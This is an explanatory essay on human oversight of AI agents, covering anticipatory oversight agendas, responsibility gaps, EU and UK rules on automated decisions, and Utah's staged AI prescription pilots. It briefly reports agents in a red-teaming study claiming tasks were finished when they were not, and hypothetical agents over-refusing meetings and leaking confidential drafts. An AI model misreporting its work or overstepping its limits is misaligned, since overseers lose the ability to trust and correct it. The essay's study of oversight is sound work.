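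The distinction helps explain why agents are hard to oversee. In Baum and colleagues' example of the research leader, her agent had a good near reason for declining each meeting, but together the refusals conflicted with her distant commitment to supervising students. In their second case, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asked for it and whose work it bears on. After half a dozen such exchanges, confidential work is circulating far more widely than the research leader would have allowed.

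Approving every message would mean doing the delegated work herself. If she relied on a review instead, she would see the pattern only after the students had missed their meetings and the manuscript was out.

Managers have always faced something similar when they give an employee a complex task. They usually set goals and limits beforehand and judge the result afterwards. Baum and colleagues point out that this works partly because employees learn distant reasons through training, office habits and conversation. A human secretary would probably notice within a few weeks that students matter to this professor, and could ask. An AI agent doesn't learn distant reasons in these ways, so somebody has to write them down.

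Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda. In their scheme of anticipatory oversight, the agenda has four parts. For the research leader, they might look like this:

- Purposes: keep the correspondence moving, and put supervision ahead of publicity when the two conflict.
- Limits on authority: never send unpublished work outside the group.
- Considerations for cases that the rules don't settle: students often write late because they are stuck, and a short meeting may save them a month.
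- Escalation conditions: ask her about any new kind of request, and whenever refusals to students pass three in a week.

The last condition turns a distant reason into something software can count. It also brings her back before the pattern has done much harm, unlike a review at the end of term.

The agenda needs more than fixed rules, because further facts can overturn a good default. For example, the agent may normally decline requests from journalists, but perhaps it should accept one from an old collaborator who is writing an article. The research leader is unlikely to think of that exception in advance. Baum and colleagues therefore have her inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda repeatedly, over periods from a single session to several months. She may find commitments she had never put into words, choices the agenda left open, and complaints from other people that she needs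 to consider.

Meaningful control requires software that lets the person in charge express reasons and exceptions, read the agent's record without being overwhelmed, and make changes that take effect before the next round. A system that needs months of retraining before it gives students priority would fail the last requirement.

### Four points of failure

Control that a person exercises in advance can fail at four points, which Baum and colleagues use to work out who is accountable for the result.

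| Failure | What it could look like for the research leader | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never wrote down that students come first | She does |
| Translation | She wrote it down, but the software reduced it to "decline if the slot is taken" | The provider |
| Compliance | The software stored the priority correctly, but the agent turned students away regardless | The provider |
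| Inspection | Nobody read the record of refusals | She does, unless the provider made the record unreadable |

A student who has lost a meeting cannot tell the four apart. Doing so requires the agenda as it stood that week, the form in which the software stored it, and a record of what the agent did. An insurer that keeps records only of its final payments could not tell whether its manager gave a bad instruction or its agent ignored a good one.

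For compliance failures, Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed they hadn't. An inspector who relied on the agents' reports would have missed this, so the record has to include evidence from the systems the agents act on.

Baum and colleagues argue that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on their requirements, organisations should postpone using the agent until they can meet them. This is a severe consequence, because the evidence suggests that current agents don't meet the requirements in any demanding sense. The argument is about high-risk uses, so it probably wouldn't rule out using an agent to schedule meetings. It is less clear whether it would rule out a claims agent that decides whether families can repair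 their homes.

### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the research leader did everything well. She had a sensible agenda and inspected the agent's work, but a confidential draft still leaked through an exchange that nobody could have foreseen. Who is responsible?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for what they could control and foresee. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to do either, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes little sense.

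Baum and colleagues reply by separating blame from answerability, the duty to explain what happened and why. The collaborator whose draft leaked is entitled to ask the research leader for an explanation. The leader can justify what she did by showing that her agenda was right, or offer an excuse by conceding that the agenda had a gap and explaining why she couldn't reasonably have known. Either answer protects her from blame, but she still has to give one, even if she can't reconstruct what the agent weighed.

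They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict offences in law, which don't require intent or negligence. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and no one had an opportunity to avoid an unforeseeable leak. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the agenda proposal, responds that there are two kinds of opportunity. The research leader couldn't have stopped this leak at the time, but she could have taken precautions beforehand against leaks in general. He argues that this earlier opportunity, which came with her role, is enough to make her answerable.

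The reply is convincing but limited. It guarantees the collaborator an explanation but not compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question. It also doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, so people who think the gap consists in the absence of a culprit will think it remains. Frank Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), suggest worrying less about finding a culprit and more about a control gap, which designers close by keeping the risk of harm at a morally acceptable level. That seems the better priority for the homeowner, because she would rather keep her cabinet than get a good explanation of its loss.

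The opposite danger is that a person with little power takes all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, she argues, the nearest operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The adjuster who approves forty claims an hour would be easy to blame for a refusal, because her signature is on it and the file doesn't mention the manager who set her workload.

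Answerability without fault could make this worse if organisations ignore the difference between answering and being blamed. If an insurer asks an adjuster to "give an account", she will probably hear a threat. The third property from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offers some protection, because the adjuster should answer only for what she had the time, information and authority to change. The person who gave her 90 seconds per claim should answer for the rest. Baum and colleagues also hold that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to share out, so the research leader and the software provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

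However, their account covers a single person who supervises one or more agents. They say it would need further work to cover several people who share oversight, or an institution that acts as the principal. An insurer is an institution, and the adjuster, the coverage manager and the vendor all shape each decision. The insurer could fit the account more closely by putting one person in charge of the agenda for water claims, though her employer would still limit what she could put on that agenda.

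### Paper control and unforeseen cases

Anticipatory oversight produces a lot of paperwork, but an insurer could keep an agenda, hold a monthly inspection and log every revision without changing how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues admit that their scheme can become theatre in this way. They argue that its requirements at least make the problem easier to detect, since an agenda without reasons, or inspections that never look at patterns, should arouse suspicion.

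Someone has to check whether human control is real, and a company has little reason to expose its own empty procedures. An outside auditor could use the tracking test instead of reading the paperwork. She would change one instruction in the agenda given to a copy of the insurer's system, rerun old claims and check whether the right payments changed. Even a well-documented agenda provides no control if it makes no difference to any payment.

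The remaining objection is that nobody can write rules for cases they haven't imagined, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Baum and colleagues rely on revising the agenda, which can also require the agent to ask about anything new. But an agent may not recognise a case as new, and revision helps only people in later cases. Baum and colleagues also concede that luck matters, because even a careful person's agenda may happen not to cover the case that arises.

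The strength of this objection depends on whether the insurer can repair the first mistake. Improving the agenda won't bring back a scrapped cabinet, so control in advance doesn't replace a person's approval of irreversible actions.

### Is competence the only ground for a limit?

Most of the reasons for escalation so far concern mistakes. If those were the only reasons, the limits should disappear as AI systems improve, and an agent that was always right would never need to ask anyone.

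Liu and Xu would keep some limits. They hold that people must set the goals of AI systems and keep the power to reject or change decisions that affect life, safety and social justice. Their example is a self-driving car that must put either its passengers or pedestrians at risk. People in different cultures disagree about whom to prioritize, so society should decide collectively rather than leave the choice to a programmer or the technology alone. Their argument therefore applies to any person or AI system that decides for others without a mandate.

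The same reasoning applies to the insurer's choice to read "sudden" generously after a flood. Even if the agent would choose more wisely than the directors, the money and the promise to policyholders belong to the company, and its directors answer to shareholders and regulators for both.

The counterargument is that refusing a better decision-maker harms people. Suppose the agent is right about the cause of damage in 98% of claims and adjusters are right in 90%. If the insurer has people decide 10,000 claims on principle, they will make 1,000 mistakes where the agent would have made 200. Many of the extra 800 will hurt homeowners, most of whom would surely give up the human decision to get their kitchens repaired. The argument is stronger still in medicine, where insisting on human judgement could mean that more patients' cancers are missed.

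The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they work best for different questions. Whether a hose had dripped for months is a question of fact, and the 98% has a clear meaning for such questions. If the agent is that much better, a rule that people must decide anyway is hard to defend. But no test could score an answer to how generous an insurer should be after a flood, so calling the agent "better" at this assumes a view of what the insurer owes people. That view needs to come from someone with the standing to hold it.

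People can keep the right to decide without deciding each case themselves. The directors can set a generous policy and let the agent apply it to 10,000 homes, so homeowners benefit from its accuracy. But the directors must be able to take the decision back from the agent. If the company no longer employs anyone who can assess a damaged kitchen, they still formally have that right but couldn't use it for long.

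AI companies disagreed publicly over this question in November 2026. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and think people should do so in many cases. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke publicly in favour of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

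According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its report. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

On these accounts, Amodei, Altman and Wang all want people to remain in charge of society. The views Axios attributed to some Anthropic employees go further, though the phrase "in many cases" could cover anything from medical diagnosis to government. Altman and Wang could accept the argument from competence for diagnosis, that an AI should make the decision because it makes fewer mistakes, without giving up their position. To extend that argument to government, its defenders would have to explain how anyone could measure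 whether the AI governs better, and how people could remove it if they disagreed.

Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to an agent that completes the same task thousands of times. Deciding whether to pay for one kitchen is clearly a task. But if the agent's own interpretation of "sudden" determines what every policyholder in a state can recover, it has in effect made a policy, even though it settled one claim at a time. The insurer can prevent that by having the coverage manager choose the interpretation and checking that payments change when she changes it.

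## What does the law require of a human in the decision?

A coverage manager who decides what "sudden" means can control thousands of payments without reading any of the claims. European and British lawmakers have mostly wanted a person closer to the individual case, and they have three ways to achieve this. The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a system to build it so that people can oversee it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the decisions that a machine makes alone. Britain's main approach since February 2026 has been to let the machine decide and give the person affected a right to human review afterwards. Suppose the insurer sells home policies in both Dublin and Manchester, so it has to consider all three.

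### Building a system that people can oversee

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring a person's credit, and others because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires these systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider, the company that develops the system, can build oversight measures into it, specify measures for its customers to carry out, or do both.

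A system that reviews applications for life insurance is high-risk. Its provider would have to enable the underwriters who oversee it to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. They should know, for example, if it has seen few applicants over 80.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. If the system gives an applicant a 7, they need to know what it measures.
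- Decide in any particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias is the weakest of these because it requires only awareness, and the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that training people about AI doesn't fully protect them from the bias. The stop button suits a machine that can stand still, but an agent that has paid part of a claim and not yet told the homeowner why isn't in a safe state just because it has stopped.

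For most systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but doesn't require them to look at any particular case, so an underwriter on the loop could be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces on camera. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

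The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's own duties, the deployer being the organisation that uses a high-risk system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system on the Act's list of uses makes or helps to make decisions about them. An insurer that allowed its underwriters 90 seconds per application would struggle to argue that they had the necessary support.

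Compliance is hard to check, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is entirely about that problem. An inspector can easily confirm that the stop button exists and that the underwriters attended a course. Finding out whether the underwriters would notice a bad recommendation is harder, because someone has to test them with bad recommendations.

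### Who is bound, and when

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on several articles, including 14 and 26, but that clause sets no deadline.

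Many older systems will be exempt. If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An insurer and its regulator could easily disagree about whether replacing one language model with a newer one is a significant change.

The agent that handles flooded-kitchen claims appears to fall outside Article 14. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, explains that the high-risk uses in insurance are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which gives examples of what the high-risk list covers, excludes even the handling of health insurance claims. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, is different from assessing or pricing a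 risk, though it accepts that the outcome might still affect how much the customer benefits from the insurance.

By contrast, a system that recommends whether to grant someone unemployment benefit is high-risk, even if a case handler makes the decision. The Act's coverage depends mainly on what the system is for, so adding a person to the process doesn't usually remove the duties. The Act has a narrow exemption for preparatory work. The Commission would exempt a system that only summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, provided the case handler must review the relevant information in the original reports. Otherwise, the case handler might miss a decisive remark that the summary left out.

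### When a score is the decision

The GDPR does apply to the kitchen claim, because it covers personal data in any industry. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

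A December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice (SCHUFA, C-634/21) largely prevents companies from avoiding Article 22 by having one company do the calculation and another announce the result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about a loan applicant to a lender, which then turned the applicant down. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases.

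The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the lender would have to answer for the decision but generally couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so under Article 22.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening the article so that a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The exception covers only automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, and European regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, so an insurer that already employs adjusters can't be sure it qualifies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its later *Assessment of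 the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the member governments' negotiations in the Council that appeared to drop the change.

The reform has not become law. EU governments agreed a common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the institutions have to wait until the European Parliament settles its own position. The Parliament's work had paused at some point because of a split in its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. Until the institutions agree, the insurer's Dublin office has to work with Article 22 as the court read it.

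### Britain lets the machine decide

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Article 22 banned significant decisions made by machine alone, with a few exceptions, while the new articles generally allow them, with safeguards. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the new Act, the company must give people information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

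Tighter rules remain for sensitive data such as medical records. If a decision relies even partly on such data, a machine may make it alone only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a recognised public interest and a contract or law calls for the decision. So if the homeowner asks for temporary housing because of her asthma and hasn't given that consent, the agent will usually have to pass the request to an adjuster, however confident it is.

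One argument for the British approach is that it lets companies be honest about automated decisions. A ban on decisions by machine alone gives a company a reason to add a person just to avoid the ban. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has known about this for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that a decision someone merely "rubber-stamped" still came under the old Article 22, and that reviewers were not to apply the system's recommendation routinely. Under the new rules, an insurer can admit that its AI agent decides alone and offer the safeguards.

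Companies still have some reason to avoid labelling their decisions as automated, since safeguards cost money. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's effects, reports that in 2024 only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data said they made decisions by machine alone, though 10% of large ones did. Many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead, and the ICO infers that many of these systems keep some human involvement. Some surely do, but the classification doesn't show whether the people involved ever change a decision.

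### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under the British rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March, sets out what the person involved should do. She should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome. She needs the ability to influence that outcome, and the discretion and authority to change the decision. She should be trained in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The company should apply these tests every time and record her involvement.

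The review has to come before the company applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. An insurer that holds its refusal letters overnight would meet this condition if an adjuster considered each one before it was sent. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags that an employee is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. In another, a bank's system sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. This doesn't count, so offering a review afterwards doesn't make the decision a human one.

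An adjuster who sees only "pay £6,500, cabinet excluded" might pass most of these tests, because she sees the claim in time and has the power to refuse it. But she hasn't taken into account the facts behind the decision unless she opens the photograph and reads the plumber's note.

The ICO consulted on the draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, and the guidance was still a draft in June. The ICO says in its overview page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), that it will withdraw the previous version once the new one is finished, and that the new one will also feed into a statutory code of practice. Ministers can override parts of the guidance, because Article 22D lets them specify by regulation kinds of case in which there is, or isn't, meaningful involvement.

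### A thousand claims

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims in Manchester, settles 900 alone and escalates 100 to adjusters. The ICO's draft treats each decision separately, so the adjusters' work on the 100 doesn't count as human involvement in the other 900, even if the insurer describes it all as one process with people in it. The draft also rules out ad hoc spot checks as a substitute, because some decisions would go unchecked.

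The number of solely automated decisions isn't necessarily 900, though. The ICO doesn't count it as a decision by the system when software merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and lets software turn away the rest. With invented figures, the 1,000 claims might divide like this:

| What happened | Claims | Solely automated? |
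|---|---|---|
| The agent applied a fixed rule, such as refusing claims dated before the policy began | 200 | Probably not, because the rule's author decided |
| The agent weighed photographs and invoices and settled the claim | 700 | Yes |
| An adjuster read the evidence and could change the result | 60 | No |
| An adjuster approved the agent's answer without looking at the evidence | 40 | Yes |

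That makes 740. If an adjuster also reads a random 50 of the 700 before the insurer pays them, those 50 may move out of the group, but the other 650 stay in it. If she reads them after payment, all 700 stay.

The safeguards apply only to significant decisions. The ICO lists the provision or denial of insurance among the effects to consider, but a dispute over £40 may matter a lot to one customer and hardly at all to another. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* highlights the ICO's view that a company should give everyone the safeguards unless it is confident that it can tell the two groups apart. An insurer rarely knows how much £40 matters to a customer, so it should probably offer the safeguards on all 740.

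In Dublin, the decisions on the same 700 claims are solely automated under Article 22, so the insurer needs one of the exceptions before the agent may settle any that significantly affect the homeowner. It is less certain whether Article 22 covers the 100 escalated claims. If adjusters draw strongly on the agent's recommendation, a homeowner could argue from the SCHUFA ruling that the recommendation was itself the decision. That case concerned a score that one company sent to another, so a court might not extend it to advice within a single insurer. The ruling would apply more closely if the insurer bought a "probability of gradual damage" score from an outside vendor and refused nearly every claim with a high score.

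The court also gave no figure for "strongly". An insurer whose adjusters overturn 2 of every 100 recommendations would look worse than one whose adjusters overturn 20, although a low rate can also mean that the agent is usually right. The insurer would have better evidence if it planted errors in some recommendations and recorded how many its adjusters caught.

The AI Act doesn't cover home claims. If it did, someone would have to be able to oversee the agent's work on all 1,000 claims, but wouldn't have to review each one. The same rule would apply to the 900 and the 100.

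Under both data protection regimes, the agent's uncertainty largely determines which homeowners have a person judge their claims. If the insurer lowers the escalation threshold, more claims become solely automated. When the agent is confident but wrong about the dark wood, the homeowner will be among the 700 whose only protection is the right to ask for a review.

### A review for those who ask

Suppose the agent gets 35 of its 700 claims (5%) wrong, overpaying 20 and refusing 15 that it should have paid. The overpaid claimants won't complain. If a third of those wrongly refused ask for a person to review their claims, and the person gets every case right, the insurer corrects five mistakes and leaves 30, including ten wrongful refusals.

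The duty to inform people will lead more of them to ask only if the letter is specific. A homeowner who reads "gradual damage" has nothing to dispute. If she reads "the dark wood in photograph four suggests a leak of several weeks", she might reply that she spilled paint there in March.

That reply is an advantage of later review because the homeowner can add facts missing from the file, while an adjuster who checks the claim beforehand may see only what the agent saw. Later review also costs the insurer nothing when nobody objects. But it works badly for irreversible steps, such as scrapping the cabinet, and it doesn't remove automation bias if the reviewer begins by reading the agent's refusal.

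### Does the author of the rules count?

In the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues propose, a person exercises much of her control by setting purposes, limits and escalation conditions before the agent acts. Under the ICO's draft, this doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The draft excludes "merely designing or building" an automated system because that happens long before any decision about a real person and can't directly alter a specific outcome.

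Taken literally, that is too strong. If reversing the coverage manager's ruling on "sudden" would change the payment for the kitchen, she has affected a specific outcome. She also issues rulings while the agent is at work, so she isn't merely a designer. But she has affected the kitchen claim only as one of a class of claims. She doesn't know this homeowner or what the plumber wrote, and she wouldn't notice if the claim were the exception her ruling should have allowed for. She still wouldn't be involved in the decision by the ICO's tests.

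The two approaches catch different mistakes, so an insurer that uses only one is exposed to those the other would catch. An adjuster who reads one file can catch the remark about the new hose. The coverage manager will never see that remark, but she can find a pattern in a winter's refusals that no single file would show, such as the agent turning down older houses more often than it should, and correct it for everyone. Data protection law gives rights to individuals, so it makes sense for the legal test to be whether anyone considered the individual's case. Anticipatory oversight is meant to keep an agent in line with the purposes of whoever is responsible for it, across more decisions than anyone could read.

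The payment card example complicates this, because in it a decision made in advance does count, provided the rule leaves nothing to evaluate. Suppose the coverage manager replaces "sudden" with a limit of 72 hours, and smart meters time every leak. The agent then only compares two numbers, so the ICO might not regard its refusals as automated decisions. A homeowner whose leak lasted 73 hours would then lose her right under these provisions to ask for a person, although a rigid rule is most likely to be unfair in a case like hers. An insurer could use such a rule to avoid the safeguards, and the final guidance would be better if it addressed this.

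Article 14 of the AI Act combines the two kinds of control. The provider must plan for oversight before it sells the system, and people must be able to exercise it while the system runs. The law firm DLA Piper argues that the AI Act and data protection law increasingly call for the same things in practice. It advises companies to record when reviewers override a system and to use patterns of disagreement to update the model or its rules. For the insurer, this would mean that whenever an adjuster reinstates a cabinet, the coverage manager has a reason to review her own ruling.

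### No number in the law

None of these rules sets a minimum confidence level for a system to act without a person. The numbers in Articles 14 and 26 refer to people and time, such as two people to confirm a biometric match and six months of logs. The terms that bear on the escalation threshold, "commensurate", "meaningful" and "draws strongly", are not quantified.

This is reasonable because the costs of reviews and errors vary from one decision to the next. If a review costs £5, a mistake costs £40 and the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile only when the system's confidence is below 87.5%. A legal minimum of 95% would waste adjusters' time on such claims and still be far too low for the email about switching the electricity back on. It would also rely on the system's own confidence estimates, which are often too high. A vendor could comply by training its model to report higher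 confidence without making it more accurate.

But vague terms let each company choose its own threshold, so one insurer might set it at 95% and another at 75%. When the agent is 80% sure, the first insurer sends the claim to an adjuster and the second lets the agent refuse it, though one such refusal in five will be wrong. Both insurers can describe their oversight as proportionate, and a homeowner cannot tell which threshold hers uses. The meaning of vague terms also takes years to settle. The GDPR had applied for more than five years before the SCHUFA ruling established that a score could be a decision.

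Lawmakers could require each company to disclose its threshold and the prices behind it, which would let a regulator compare the two insurers without imposing one figure on both. If they wanted a single number for every company, they could set it for something an outsider can measure, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch for their involvement to count as meaningful. British ministers may already have the power to set such a standard under Article 22D. But reviewers miss so many errors that a demanding standard might disqualify most of the human review that companies now rely on.

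## How should the limits change as a system proves reliable?

An insurer that has an adjuster approve every payment at first will want to stop once the AI agent has done well for a while. Staged delegation, which Utah is trying with real patients, sets in advance how well the agent must do and for how long. The agent starts under full review, gains freedom each time it passes a test, and loses that freedom if something goes wrong.

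### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began letting an AI system write acne prescriptions for adults in Utah, at prices starting from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. She gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

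The system has few choices to make. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page limits it to low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and forbids it to order oral drugs. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. These "hard stops" apply however confident the system is.

Review loosens in three stages:

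| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state also requires that the system has missed no hard stops. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the checks differently, with one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. The state's page supports the company's version.

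When the system passes a stage, the checking loosens, but no drugs are added to the list. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla, the company can't offer anything outside its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any change to it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible:

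(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no errors in 100 cases, the bound is 3%, and with none in 500 it is 0.6%. A system that gets 3% of cases wrong would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing a first stage of 100 cases without an error.

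Whether a 3% error rate is low enough depends on how much reviews and errors cost. An insurer that drops a £5 review of each claim saves money only if errors cost less than £5 per claim on average. At a 3% error rate, the average error must cost less than £5 ÷ 0.03, or about £167.

| Clean cases | Error rate could be up to | Dropping a £5 review is safe if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
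| 60 | 5% | £100 |
| 100 | 3% | £167 |
| 500 | 0.6% | £833 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | £5,000 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | £1 million |

The last row is the email about switching the electricity back on, which will always need review.

Nolla's target of 95% agreement is weaker than a clean record. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Legion Health's AI system, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot, faces a stricter test. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that, after an initial 250 cases, the system must reach 99% agreement on the next 1,000. Even with ten disagreements in those 1,000 cases, the upper limit on the true rate would be below 2%.

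Disagreement needn't mean error, since a physician may prefer azelaic acid for a patient who would do just as well on clindamycin. A missed hard stop is an error, and on this point the first 100 cases contain much less evidence than the number suggests. If only eight of the 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the system catches all eight, it could still be missing up to 31% of such patients. (With so few cases 3/n is too rough, so that figure comes from the full formula.)

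The bound also fails if a company can restart the count after each error. A system that is wrong 3% of the time would more likely than not produce at least one error-free run of 100 in 20 attempts. Under Utah's policy, a missed benchmark stops the advance rather than merely extending the trial.

### Missed errors and unfamiliar cases

A case that counts as clean may still contain a mistake that nobody noticed. If reviewers notice half of all errors, 100 apparently clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 6%, twice the usual bound. If they did no better than the paid testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the bound would be about 22%.

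Two physicians should catch more errors than one. If each independently misses 30% of errors, both will miss only 9%. In practice they will probably miss some of the same errors, especially if both see the system's prescription before they look at the patient's face. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but some of that agreement may have been deference. A better test would be to have the physician choose a treatment from the photographs first, then compare it with the system's.

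It also matters who employs the reviewers. Doctronic, another company, runs a Utah pilot that renews existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, results from the pilot's first five months suggested that the system generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Utah has since started an independent review.

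The rule of three also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 drugs, and at one point it could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug on average. If only ten of those prescriptions were for one group of drugs, a clean record could still have hidden an error rate of up to 26% in that group. The state changed the agreement so that each group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions for drugs in that group. A clean record then lowers the bound for the group to 1.2%, although a rarely used drug within it might still have almost no record.

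Allowing a new kind of task is a bigger step. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Doctronic's founders hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics, if renewals proved safe. But a renewal starts from a diagnosis that a physician has already made, so even 10,000 perfect renewals would be little evidence that the system can diagnose. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns of such "scope creep". In her experience, people who accept one use of AI in healthcare soon end up allowing far more than they had envisioned.

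### When users set their own limits

Most people who use AI agents have no set stages for relaxing the limits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what they do instead, drawing on millions of interactions with the company's models from late 2025 and early 2026. Some of the data came from Claude Code, which then still asked for approval of each action by default.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

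The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall may reflect a rush of new users, or people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

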